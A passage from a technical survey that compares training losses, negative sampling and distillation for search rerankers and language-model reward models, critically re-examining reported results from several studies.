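| DistillRankNet | 3.52 | 0.402 | 0.459 | 0.492 | 0.434 |
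| ADR-MSE | 3.74 | 0.400 | 0.456 | 0.489 | 0.431 |
| Hinge | 3.78 | 0.429 | 0.469 | 0.509 | 0.428 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 5.59 | 0.398 | 0.420 | 0.463 | 0.343 |

LoTTE, a set of search queries on specialized topics, and Robust04, a collection of older news articles, are the cleanest tests of generalization. BEIR is a weaker test because it wasn't entirely new: the researchers had used small samples of it to choose which version of each model to keep.

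Binary cross-entropy performed worst, and it fell further behind on unfamiliar text. It trailed InfoNCE by 0.060 on MS MARCO and by 0.115 on Robust04. Morand and colleagues tuned the learning rates and batch sizes with binary cross-entropy, which should have helped it, if anything. A better loss could also make up for a smaller model. On LoTTE, a 32-million-parameter model trained with MarginMSE scored 0.516, while a 150-million-parameter model from the same family trained with binary cross-entropy scored 0.509.

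The order of the other losses is less certain. By the researchers' test, two losses differ significantly only if their average ranks are at least 1.451 apart. InfoNCE is significantly better than every loss except MarginMSE. MarginMSE, which they place in the top group, isn't significantly better than DistillRankNet, ADR-MSE or hinge.

They also call some losses, including InfoNCE and MarginMSE, "statistically equivalent", but they treat any difference under 0.05 as negligible. That margin is more than twice the average gain in *RankT5*, so two "equivalent" losses could still differ enough to matter in practice.

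Model size also had an effect that the averages don't show. DistillRankNet trailed InfoNCE by 0.111 on LoTTE with the smallest backbone but by only 0.016 with the largest. Very small models may be unable to reproduce RankZephyr's rankings.

Giving more weight to the top of the ranking didn't help in this comparison. ADR-MSE does this, but it scored nearly the same as DistillRankNet, which doesn't. The two losses also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't directly test LambdaRank's approach.

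### Harder negatives

The main comparison varies both the loss and the source of negatives (the wrong passages used in training), so it can't isolate the effect of the loss. Hinge and binary cross-entropy used negatives from BM25, while InfoNCE used negatives from the top 500 results of ColBERTv2, a late-interaction retriever that finds more convincing wrong answers.

Morand and colleagues therefore retrained three of the backbones with hinge and binary cross-entropy, using the same kind of negatives as InfoNCE, seven passages drawn at random from ColBERTv2's top 500. InfoNCE still scored higher, which suggests that the loss itself has some advantage. But hinge loss now matched or beat distillation from RankZephyr in many of the tests. With a 150-million-parameter backbone, hinge loss averaged 0.56 on LoTTE and Robust04, compared with 0.53 for both DistillRankNet and ADR-MSE.

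The researchers conclude that good negatives matter at least as much as the loss. The comparison with distillation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. First, the candidates still differed, because RankZephyr had ordered ColBERTv2's top 50 passages while hinge used the top 500. Second, with BM25 negatives, hinge loss on this backbone had already beaten DistillRankNet on LoTTE (0.556 to 0.543), though it lost on Robust04 (0.452 to 0.496).

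Harder negatives may also explain why InfoNCE did so well with only eight passages per list, when softmax loss in *RankT5* needed 20 or more. If an irrelevant passage scores five points below the relevant one, the gradient of the InfoNCE loss with respect to its score is less than 0.01, so the reranker learns almost nothing from it. A random draw from 1,000 results contains many such passages, and a longer list is more likely to include at least one hard negative.

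### Negatives that answer the query

MS MARCO's editors left many good answers unlabeled. A good retriever ranks these answers near the top of its results, where developers look for hard negatives, so the hardest negatives are often good answers. Search researchers call these false negatives.

When Morand and colleagues drew InfoNCE's seven negatives from ColBERTv2's top 50 results instead of its top 500, InfoNCE went from the best-performing loss to the one with the lowest scores in every group of tests. They attribute the drop to false negatives, although they didn't count them.

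Sampling negatives from deeper in the ranking makes false negatives much less likely. Suppose ten unlabeled passages answer a query, and all of them are in the top 50 along with the labeled one. If the negatives are seven random passages from the other 49, there is an 82% chance that at least one is a false negative. If they come from the top 500, the chance is 13%.

False negatives also have a disproportionate effect on training. Suppose A is the labeled passage, B is an equally good passage that was never labeled, and the reranker correctly gives both a score of 2. C and D are irrelevant and score 0 and −1. InfoNCE treats B, C and D as negatives and lowers all their scores, but B gets 84% of the total reduction. The better the reranker is at recognizing good passages, the more strongly InfoNCE lowers B's score.

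Morand and colleagues think InfoNCE is especially sensitive to false negatives. They may be right, but they didn't train hinge loss on the top 50, and hinge has the same weakness in this example, where it would lower only B because C and D already trail A by more than a point. More generally, Trabelsi and colleagues note that pairwise losses are more sensitive to label errors than pointwise ones, because one wrong label puts several pairs in the wrong order.

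One remedy is to take negatives from further down the results, where fewer are mislabeled but they are also easier to tell from relevant documents. Another is to have language models relabel the hard negatives, which is how the training collection RLHN was made. A third is distillation. If a MarginMSE teacher gives A and B the same score, the target gap between them is zero, so the loss does not push their scores apart.

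### Learning from a stronger model's scores

In *Distillation versus Contrastive Learning*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared distillation with training on labels more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reranker on MS MARCO labels with InfoNCE, then used it as the teacher for rerankers from the same Qwen2.5 family. For each student, they also trained a model of the same size on the labels, using the same queries and passages.

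In distillation, softmax turns the teacher's scores for a list into shares that add up to 1, and does the same for the student's. The loss is the KL divergence between them:

loss = Σ p_teacher · log( p_teacher / p_student )

where the sum runs over the passages in the list. If the teacher's shares are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, the student learns that B is nearly as good as A. A label that marks only A as relevant would teach it that B is wrong.

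The table gives mean reciprocal rank for MS MARCO and average nDCG@10 for 13 BEIR datasets.

| Parameters | MS MARCO, labels | MS MARCO, distilled | BEIR, labels | BEIR, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.421 | 0.435 | 0.533 | 0.531 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.435 | 0.439 | 0.553 | 0.567 |
| 3 billion | 0.439 | 0.447 | 0.562 | 0.576 |
| 7 billion | 0.448 | 0.447 | 0.565 | 0.558 |

Distillation raised the BEIR average by 0.014 for the two middle sizes. It made almost no difference for the smallest model, even though that model gained the most on MS MARCO. When the student was as large as the teacher, distillation lowered the BEIR average slightly. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend distillation only when a larger, stronger teacher is available. These differences are small, and Xu and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds.

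A student model can generalize better than its teacher. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 0.576 on BEIR, while its teacher scored 0.565. The researchers attribute this to one dataset, Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions. But based on their scores for individual datasets, the student still leads without Quora, by 0.555 to about 0.546.

They repeated the experiment with RLHN, which covers seven datasets and has the relabeled negatives. For the 3-billion model, distillation's lead shrank from 0.014 to 0.002, as expected if distillation helps partly by correcting false negatives. But for the 0.5-billion model, distillation went from 0.002 behind to 0.005 ahead. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because RLHN also covers more subjects than MS MARCO and made several of the test datasets familiar to the rerankers. Distillation stayed ahead at every amount of training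 data on the seven datasets that were still new to them, but training on labels eventually overtook it on the familiar ones.

### Why the two studies disagree about distillation

Morand and colleagues question whether distillation is worth the effort, while Xu and colleagues favor it. They tested different kinds of distillation, so their results conflict less than their conclusions.

In their main comparison, Morand and colleagues trained models with hinge and MarginMSE losses, both on pairs with BM25 negatives. The main difference was that hinge used labels and MarginMSE used a teacher's scores. MarginMSE scored higher by 0.035 on BEIR, 0.019 on LoTTE and 0.030 on Robust04. The two losses also have different formulas, so the teacher's scores may not explain the whole gap, but the result fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a teacher's scores help.

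The two distillation losses that did worse, DistillRankNet and ADR-MSE, used only the order of the passages, which doesn't show how much better one passage is than another. If RankZephyr ranks two equally good passages 7th and 8th, DistillRankNet keeps pushing their scores apart, while MarginMSE would keep them close.

Another possible explanation is that InfoNCE benefited from more variety within each training step. With the larger backbones, each InfoNCE step covered four queries with eight passages each, while each step for the order-based losses used a single query with 50 passages. A fairer test would give the student the same passages and the same teacher, and vary only whether it learns from the teacher's scores or from the order they imply.

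### Pairs or lists

Seetharaman and colleagues' scaling study also compared losses. Each training list for the pairwise and listwise losses had one relevant passage and ten negatives. The final scores on MS MARCO were:

| Loss | 400 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RankNet (pairwise) | 0.373 | 0.378 |
| ListNet (listwise) | 0.365 | 0.373 |
| Binary cross-entropy (pointwise) | 0.352 | 0.358 |

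Pointwise training came last again and gained less from additional training steps than pairwise or listwise training. Pairwise training beat listwise training by only 0.005 for the largest model, although the study's text gives the difference as about 0.02. These tests all used familiar kinds of queries, so they don't show which loss generalizes best.

Morand and colleagues conclude the opposite about size, that InfoNCE overtakes the pairwise MarginMSE as models grow, but their scores only partly support this. At 150 million parameters, InfoNCE scored higher on LoTTE (0.580 to 0.560), but MarginMSE scored higher on BEIR (0.527 to 0.507). MarginMSE also had a teacher and InfoNCE didn't, so this comparison doesn't show whether lists are better than pairs.

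The most consistent finding in search is that losses that compare results generalize better than losses that judge each result separately. Reward models have little to gain from this finding because the Bradley-Terry loss already compares responses. A longer list of responses could still help by including more that are hard to tell from the best one, but those are also the most likely to be mislabeled.

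## Do listwise losses improve reward models?

Direct tests don't show that listwise losses improve reward models. One study reports a large gain from a listwise loss, but its pairwise and regression models look badly undertrained. In a test on robot control, a pairwise loss usually did better than a listwise loss on the same ranked lists. No published experiment seems to have trained a large reward model with both kinds of loss on the same ranked responses. The Bradley-Terry loss is still the usual choice, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for preference pairs.

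### What a ranking adds to its pairs

Some losses called "listwise" are actually pairwise. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a listwise loss as the sum of the pairwise loss over every pair in the list, and gives the Plackett-Luce model as an alternative.

Pairwise and listwise losses use the same information, because a ranking of four responses determines the winner of all six pairs and can be recovered from those winners. The listwise Plackett-Luce loss only weights the comparisons differently.

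A ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another, and a listwise model can't learn an absolute scale from order alone, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims otherwise on both points. Responses A, B and C rank in that order whether their true quality is 10, 9 and 1 or 10, 2 and 1. Adding 5 to every score leaves the Plackett-Luce probabilities unchanged, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) points out, so training can't determine the overall level of the scores.

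Plackett-Luce does have some theoretical advantages. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes a proof by Lee, Yi and Oh that a model can learn more per sample from longer rankings. But when they split the same rankings into pairs and used a Bradley-Terry model, it did better than Plackett-Luce in practice and took less computation. When a preference is almost certain, a small change in it can greatly alter a model's predictions for other preferences. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that Plackett-Luce is less sensitive to such changes than Bradley-Terry.

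Quality scores, unlike ranks, show how far apart responses are, and ListNet can use them. If five responses have scores of 0.92, 0.71, 0.58, 0.32 and 0.14, softmax turns these into target shares of 28%, 23%, 20%, 16% and 13%. The reward model matches the targets exactly when its own scores have the same gaps as the quality scores.

### A large gain on graded explanations

Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, report the strongest result for a listwise loss. Their reward models score explanations of how two sentences are related. In one example, the reward model has to rank five explanations of why "A man is playing guitar on stage" entails "A musician is performing".

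People wrote only the best explanation, and templates produced the other four. A formula gave each explanation a partly random score within a range for its level. The table shows these ranges and the scores two trained models gave the explanations in the guitar example.

| Level | Explanation | Score range in the data | Regression | ListNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Playing guitar on stage is a musical performance | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
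| Good | Playing guitar is performing music | 0.50 to 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Fair | The first sentence supports the second | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Poor | The sentences contradict each other (wrong) | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Nonsense | A sentence about penguins and umbrellas | 0.00 to 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

The regression model learned to predict each score by minimizing squared error. Bailleux and colleagues compared this loss with four others, including ApproxNDCG, a smooth approximation of nDCG. The next table gives the Spearman correlation between the predicted and correct orders (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation), the range of the predicted scores, and, in the last column, the number of steps policy training took to converge.

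| Loss | Spearman correlation | Score range | Policy training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.512 | 0.04 | never converged |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.547 | 0.16 | 3,200 |
| RankNet | 0.682 | 0.43 | 1,800 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.721 | 0.61 | 1,400 |
| ListNet | 0.920 | 0.85 | 1,000 |

The policy was GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019. After training with the ListNet reward model, it made errors in 9% of its explanations, compared with 18% for Bradley-Terry and 34% for regression. The researchers attribute the higher error rates to "score compression", meaning that regression and Bradley-Terry give good and bad explanations such similar scores that the policy gets little signal about which are better.

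### Why the other losses did so badly

RankNet and the Bradley-Terry model use the same loss for a single pair, so the formula can't explain why RankNet scored 0.682 and the Bradley-Terry model 0.547. RankNet used all ten pairs in each list of five. The Bradley-Terry model probably used fewer, because the study describes its computation as growing in proportion to list length, while RankNet's grows with the square of the length. If so, the gap shows the benefit of more comparisons per explanation.

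RankNet seems to have underfit its training data, unless the researchers rescaled its scores before reporting them. Its scores span a range of 0.43, so even the largest gap between two explanations corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability of only 61%. Yet in the training data, the gold explanation always beats the nonsense one, because their score ranges don't overlap. Training should have pushed RankNet's scores for the two several points apart.

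The regression result is even harder to explain. A model that recognizes the five levels would minimize squared error by predicting the average score for each, roughly 0.85, 0.68, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15. These predictions would be about as spread out as ListNet's. The levels were easy to recognize, since four larger language models trained with ListNet had a correlation of 1.000. A regression model that gives everything about 0.5 has barely learned to tell the levels apart.

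Some of the reported numbers also conflict. The results for regression, RankNet and ApproxNDCG are identical to three decimals for two different networks, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. ListNet's correlation is 0.920 in one table and 0.751 in another when it uses RoBERTa, and 0.798 when it uses DeBERTa. If the repeated figures belong to DeBERTa, ListNet's lead over RankNet is 0.12, about half its lead in the main comparison.

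ListNet also had more information than RankNet, because it learned from the scores themselves, while RankNet learned only which explanation in each pair scored higher. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of using a list from the effect of using the size of the gaps between scores. It also doesn't test the harder distinctions that reward models have to make in practice, such as between two competent answers.

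### Would rescaling have rescued regression?

Rescaling would probably have let policy training make progress, but the reward model would still have put many explanations in the wrong order.

In the guitar example, subtracting the mean from the regression scores and dividing by their standard deviation gives 1.03, 1.03, 0.17, −0.69 and −1.54. The same step turns the ListNet scores into 1.42, 0.70, 0.01, −0.72 and −1.41. The two sets now have the same spread and the same order, except that regression ties the top two.

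The scale of the reward scores matters because training penalizes the policy for moving away from the original policy. Bailleux and colleagues report a single penalty weight, β = 0.1. At that weight, making a response 1.5 times as probable adds a penalty of 0.04 points, which is as much as the policy could gain under the regression model by going from the worst explanation to the best. ListNet's scores have a wider range, so the policy could make a response about 4,900 times as probable before the penalty canceled the gain. Multiplying the regression scores by 20 would have had the same effect as cutting β to 0.005.

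However, regression did worse overall than the guitar example suggests. Across 200 held-out lists, it ordered only 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 76% for RankNet and 87% for ListNet. Rescaling its scores would magnify the wrong differences along with the right ones. To separate the two problems, the researchers could have standardized every reward model's scores before training the policy. Any remaining difference between the policies would then have come from better ordering or more accurate relative gaps.

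### Ranked lists of robot behavior

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) compares losses more cleanly, though on simulated robots instead of text. Its reward model scores short clips of a robot arm doing tasks such as pressing a button or closing a box. A second algorithm then uses the scores to train the robot's policy.

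They built each ranked list one clip at a time:

1. Compare the new clip with the one in the middle of the list.
2. If the new clip is better, repeat with the upper half of the list. If it is worse, repeat with the lower half.
3. Stop when the clip's place is clear, or when it ties with another clip.

Each judgment yielded about 11 pairs on average, because a clip that beats one in the middle of the ranking also beats every clip ranked below that one. This assumes that preferences never form cycles.

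Choi and colleagues then trained reward models on the same lists with a pairwise loss and with ListNet. The table gives the average success rate of the resulting policies on eight tasks.

| Judgments | Pairwise loss | ListNet | Tasks on which pairwise was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74.8% | 67.0% | 5 of 8 |
| 1,000 | 82.9% | 70.1% | 6 of 8 |

With 500 judgments, almost all of the gap comes from one task, pressing a button behind a wall, where the pairwise loss leads 79.1% to 17.7%. The two losses are practically tied on the other seven tasks. With 1,000 judgments, the pairwise loss still leads by about 6 points when that task is excluded.

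ListNet was at a disadvantage because it needs scores and the lists supplied only an order. It was trained on evenly spaced scores instead, so it learned to put equal gaps between clips even where the real gaps were very different. In the study of explanations, ListNet had informative scores and did well. The two results are compatible if ListNet's advantage depends on scores that reflect the real gaps.

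The lists themselves helped much more than the choice of loss. With the same number of judgments (500), training on unrelated pairs gave an average success rate of 53.7%, compared with 74.8% for the pairwise loss on lists. These figures come from a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that leaves out the exponentials. With the exponentials and longer training, lists still raised the average from 56.7% to 74.6%.

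Most of the judgments came from the simulator's true reward instead of people. But lists also did better in a small test with 200 judgments by one of the researchers. On the two tasks where the researchers added errors to the labels, performance fell less with lists than with unrelated pairs. Robot clips are still easier to rank than chatbot responses, since a single true reward guarantees a consistent order.

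### Tests on larger reward models

The main comparisons of losses for large reward models date from 2024 and don't include a listwise loss. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 80,000 preference pairs with each of eight losses. Bradley-Terry had the best average on RewardBench, at 93.8%, and six other pairwise losses scored between 92.3% and 93.7%. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, so chance could shift a score by about half a point, and the closest variants may be just as good.

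The worst of the six losses pushed the two scores in every pair toward the same gap, even though the difference in quality varies from pair to pair. In search, a similar loss did well when a stronger model set a separate target gap for each pair.

Binary cross-entropy, with every chosen response labeled good and every rejected one bad, did clearly worst, at 87.6%. Its accuracy on chat was only 74.9%, compared with 95.8% for Bradley-Terry, although it had the best score on safety. One reason may be that rejected chat responses are often only slightly worse than the chosen ones and not actually bad, whereas responses to dangerous requests are more often plainly right or wrong.

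Judging responses separately works much better when people have rated them separately. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of responses. Annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and said how much better it was. The researchers used these labels to train reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

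| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

Regression beat plain Bradley-Terry by 1.5 points, so squared error doesn't necessarily make a reward model worse, although the study of explanations might suggest it does. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between regression and Bradley-Terry matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels.

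Combining helpfulness ratings with preferences helped because each contains information the other lacks. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them. Ratings show whether both responses are good or both are bad. Finally, moving the model's weights further in the direction they had moved during the second stage of training raised the best score to 94.1%.

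The same data also weaken the case for reading two responses together. A model that read both and picked the better one scored 90.0%, less than plain Bradley-Terry. GRAM, however, found that such models generalized better. The results may differ because the HelpSteer2 models were trained on fewer than 7,000 pairs and the GRAM models on 400,000.

### Does a reward model need the right probabilities?

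Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. They call this order consistency. If r is the true quality and r̂ the model's score, then for any two responses it requires

(r̂₁ − r̂₂) · (r₁ − r₂) > 0

The Bradley-Terry model is also trained to predict how often people will prefer one response to another. Best-of-N doesn't need that information, but policy training may.

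Suppose one policy always writes responses that score 2, while another writes responses that score 0 half the time and 3 the other half. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Squaring all the scores preserves their order, but the averages become 4 and 4.5, so the second policy now has the higher one. A policy that could always write the best possible response would have the highest average either way, but the penalty for moving away from the original policy forces such trade-offs.

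If only order matters, developers can use an ordinary classifier as the reward model. Sun and colleagues label every chosen response a win and every rejected one a loss, train a classifier on each response separately, and use its raw score as the reward. When the classifier labels both responses in a pair correctly, it ranks them correctly. If it mislabels 10% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones, it ranks at most 20% of the pairs incorrectly.

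This is the same binary cross-entropy loss that did so badly in the Skywork test, but here it generally beat Bradley-Terry. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a longer version of the study, Sun, Shen and Ton trained small models on fixed text vectors and used a separate reward model to simulate human labels. They judged each model by the quality of the response it picked from 500 candidates. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifier held up better with more errors.

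Noise may therefore explain part of the disagreement, because the Skywork researchers had carefully filtered their data. The choice of opponents may explain more. A classifier learns how likely a response is to beat a typical opponent. In the simulated data, both responses in a pair were random samples from the same language model, so opponents were comparable. The Skywork data combined several datasets that chose their pairs in different ways. Equally good responses could win in one dataset and lose in another, which harms a classifier more than a model that compares the two responses directly.

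Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models, mostly when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Their simulated labeler could score any response on a common scale, but people may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a good poem and a good proof.

### When a list is worth using

Each response in a preference dataset is usually compared only once. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public ranking of 130 chatbots, where each chatbot was compared over 26,000 times on average. A reward model has to make up for the missing comparisons by learning from similar responses. Ranking five responses to a prompt gives each response four comparisons instead of one. A developer can get this benefit with the Bradley-Terry loss by training on all ten pairs.

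When each response has its own quality score, a listwise loss can also use the size of the differences between scores. If three responses are rated 4, 3 and 1, the Bradley-Terry loss treats the first response's wins over the other two alike. ListNet trains the model to score the first response one point above the second and three points above the third. This is most useful when the responses vary widely in quality, since there is no ranking to learn if all three are rated 3.

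The scores also have to be reliable, because a single mistake affects the whole list. Suppose five responses deserve ratings of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, but an annotator gives the worst one a 4. This reverses three of the ten pairs and raises ListNet's target share for the worst response from 1% to 39%. Careful filtering can reduce such errors. When Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgments and pairs without a clear winner from the HelpSteer2 data, a measure of annotators' agreement on the strength of their preferences rose from 0.489 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect.

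Data for a better test already exist. In the Magpie datasets, which supplied most of the Skywork pairs, each prompt has five responses with scores from another reward model. The preference pairs keep only the best and worst responses, and so discard nine of the ten possible comparisons. Researchers could train the same large reward model in four ways:

- Bradley-Terry on the best and worst responses only.
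- Bradley-Terry on all ten pairs.
- A pairwise loss on all ten pairs that aims for the gaps between the given scores.
- ListNet on all five scores.

The second model's improvement over the first would show how much the extra comparisons help, and the third's improvement over the second would show how much knowing the gaps helps. There would be good evidence for the listwise loss itself only if ListNet also outperformed the third model.

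## Which responses and labels should a reward model learn from?

A reward model should train mainly on responses like those it will later score, including some that are only slightly worse than the best. But people often mislabel pairs of responses that are close in quality, so these pairs are most useful when the labels are accurate or show how strong each preference was. Only a few experiments, mostly small, test this directly on reward models. Much of the other evidence comes from training policies, which can benefit from different data than reward models do.

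### Four kinds of worse response

Rerankers learn more from hard negatives than from obviously irrelevant passages. Jin and colleagues apply this idea to chatbots by sorting worse responses into four levels of difficulty. The easiest is unrelated text, followed by a response to a similar prompt. The two hardest are bad responses to the right prompt, which the policy generates at a high or low temperature. At a low temperature, the policy stays close to its most likely response, so its mistakes tend to be more plausible.

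The table gives an example of each level for the person panicking about tomorrow's presentation. The quality gaps are measured from a good response and are invented for illustration. The last column shows how often people would choose the worse response under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Worse response | Example | What it teaches | Quality gap | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | A recipe for banana bread | Staying on topic | 6 | 0.2% |
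| Answer to a similar prompt | A six-month course in public speaking | Noticing details such as "tomorrow" | 4 | 2% |
| Poor response | "Just relax, you'll be fine" | Recognizing useful advice | 2 | 12% |
| Near miss | A good rehearsal plan that runs until 2 a.m. | Spotting a small flaw | 0.3 | 43% |

Jin and colleagues compared the four levels by using DPO to train Mathstral 7B, a language model for math, on grade-school problems. The chosen response was always a correct solution. The rejected one was a response to either a random chat prompt or a different math problem, or a wrong solution generated at a temperature of 1 or 0.7. The harder the rejected responses were, the better the trained model did on new problems.

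Math was a favorable case because every problem has a known answer, so even the near misses had reliable labels. This is rarely true of ordinary chat.

### Why near misses have the noisiest labels

In search, a false negative usually arises because nobody judged the passage. In preference data, someone has compared both responses, but the choice between two close ones is nearly random. Once a reward model has learned the right score gaps between responses, easy pairs have almost no further influence, so it then learns mostly from close pairs, which people often mislabel.

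Collecting more labels helps less for near misses than for poor responses. If five people vote on each pair, the share of wrong labels falls from 12% to about 1% for the poor response, but only from 43% to 36% for the near miss.

Shared biases are worse than random errors because they don't cancel out when votes are combined. Suppose people overrate the longer response by 0.5 points, and the longer response is the worse one. They still choose the better response 82% of the time when it is truly 2 points better, but only 45% of the time when it is 0.3 points better. In the second case, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

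Replacing people with a reward model doesn't necessarily solve this. In early experiments for *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), labels from a Skywork reward model led to much worse fine-tuned models than labels from a general language model, even though the Skywork model scored higher on RewardBench 2.

### How LARPO trains a policy

Jin and colleagues combined several ideas from search in a method called LARPO. Each round has four steps:

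1. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt, at a temperature chosen to make the worse ones hard to reject.
2. A fixed reward model scores the responses and ranks them.
3. The new responses join those from earlier rounds.
4. A ranking loss trains the policy to make the better responses more probable relative to the worse ones.

Jin and colleagues tried three losses on the policy's implicit reward. The first is InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, with the best response as the positive and the bottom three as negatives. The second, ListMLE, uses the top two and bottom two responses in ranked order. The third uses the same four responses, and they call it LambdaRank. But their formula leaves out LambdaRank's nDCG weights, so it is the pairwise RankNet loss summed over a list.

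They report average relative gains of 38.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 13.7% on MixEval-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult questions. On AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges how often a policy's responses beat a baseline's. The 38.9% matches the average of four gains over SimPO, a method related to DPO. Those four gains vary widely, as the table shows for the "LambdaRank" version. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favor longer responses.

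| Starting model | Measure | SimPO | LARPO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | Length-controlled win rate | 21.5% | 34.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-Base | Win rate | 20.8% | 37.2% | 79% |
| Mistral-Instruct | Length-controlled win rate | 32.1% | 32.9% | 2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | Win rate | 34.8% | 38.9% | 12% |

SimPO learned from a fixed dataset, while LARPO kept generating new responses. The gains therefore can't show how much the ideas from search contributed.

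### Which parts of LARPO helped?

Jin and colleagues also tested the parts separately. The next table compares the losses after three rounds of training, using length-controlled win rates.

| Loss | New responses per prompt | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise (DPO) | 2 | 41.4% | 36.4% |
| Contrastive | 4 | 43.4% | 38.4% |
| ListMLE | 4 | 49.8% | 38.0% |
| "LambdaRank" | 4 | 43.8% | 40.3% |

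They conclude that listwise losses generally work best. But DPO had half as many responses to learn from, which may explain much of the difference, and the best loss for Mistral was pairwise.

Lowering the temperature improved Gemma's results down to about 0.9. Below that, the chosen and rejected responses became too similar to tell apart, and training got worse.

Lengthening the list from four responses per prompt to ten also improved Mistral's results, with smaller gains at each step. A longer list is likely to contain both a better top response and more near misses, so the test doesn't show which of these helped.

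Reusing the responses from all earlier rounds raised Gemma's win rate from 66.6% to 72.5%. The length-controlled win rate rose only from 55.1% to 56.0%, so longer responses may account for much of the improvement.

LARPO trains a policy, so its results are only indirect evidence about reward models. Its labels come from an existing reward model, and a policy can improve by learning to write what that model already scores highly. A new reward model trained on those labels would mostly learn to copy the old one, including its mistakes on near misses.

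### Giving harder responses more weight

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, choose hard negatives by score instead of temperature. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, also trains a policy. A reward model first scores the rejected responses, and each one then gets a weight of

exp(γ · score) / (sum of exp(γ · score) over the rejected responses)

If three rejected responses score 2, 1 and 0, a γ of 1 gives them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. With γ at 5, the first gets over 99%. Zou and colleagues raise γ from −5 to 5 during training, so the policy starts by learning from the easiest rejected responses and ends with the hardest. To save computation, they draw one rejected response at a time according to these weights. Training took 64 hours, compared with 168 for a Plackett-Luce loss on the full list.

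Zou and colleagues used 100 generated responses per prompt and compared their method with ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and safety, the average margin between the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses rose from 0.35 to 2.72. They take this as a sign of fewer harmful responses. But a separate reward model gave the two policies' responses almost the same score, 0.430 for the new method and 0.431 for DPO.

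The new policy did do better with other judges. Qwen2.5-72B picked the new policy's responses in 59% of comparisons and DPO's in 14%, with the rest tied. Twenty people who rated responses to 30 prompts gave the new policy 3.93 out of 5 and DPO 3.82.

A larger margin would mean even less for a reward model, because multiplying all its scores by five makes every margin five times as large without correcting any rankings.

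Close pairs may not always deserve the most weight. LiPO, an earlier listwise method that Zou and colleagues describe, gives more weight to pairs with a large gap in quality. But *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) found several cases in which DPO learned more from two random responses than from the best and worst of six. A random pair is usually closer in quality than those two extremes, but not as close as a pair chosen for its small gap.

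### Responses from the current policy

A reward model has to judge what the policy writes, so it makes sense to train it on the policy's own responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested this by training Bradley-Terry reward models on pairs from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from both. GPT-4.1 labeled all the pairs. Each reward model then trained the policy, with these results:

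| Source of the pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Pairs from the stronger model worked worst, even though its responses were presumably better. Adding them to the policy's own pairs raised the win rate but not the score on HealthBench, a test of health advice. The researchers suspect that the extra pairs taught superficial features that a language model judge favors. GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates, which makes this more plausible.

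*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares language model judges trained on responses from a weaker model, a stronger model and the policy. Each judge improved on held-out data from its own source, but only the one trained on the policy's responses made the policy better at its task.

The evidence from training policies with DPO is more mixed. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), Mistral-Base learned more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B than from its own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also found that a policy's own responses don't always work best. This needn't conflict with the results for reward models, because a policy can learn to write better by imitating a stronger model, while a reward model that has seen only excellent responses may not recognize the policy's typical mistakes.

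### Keeping the old comparisons

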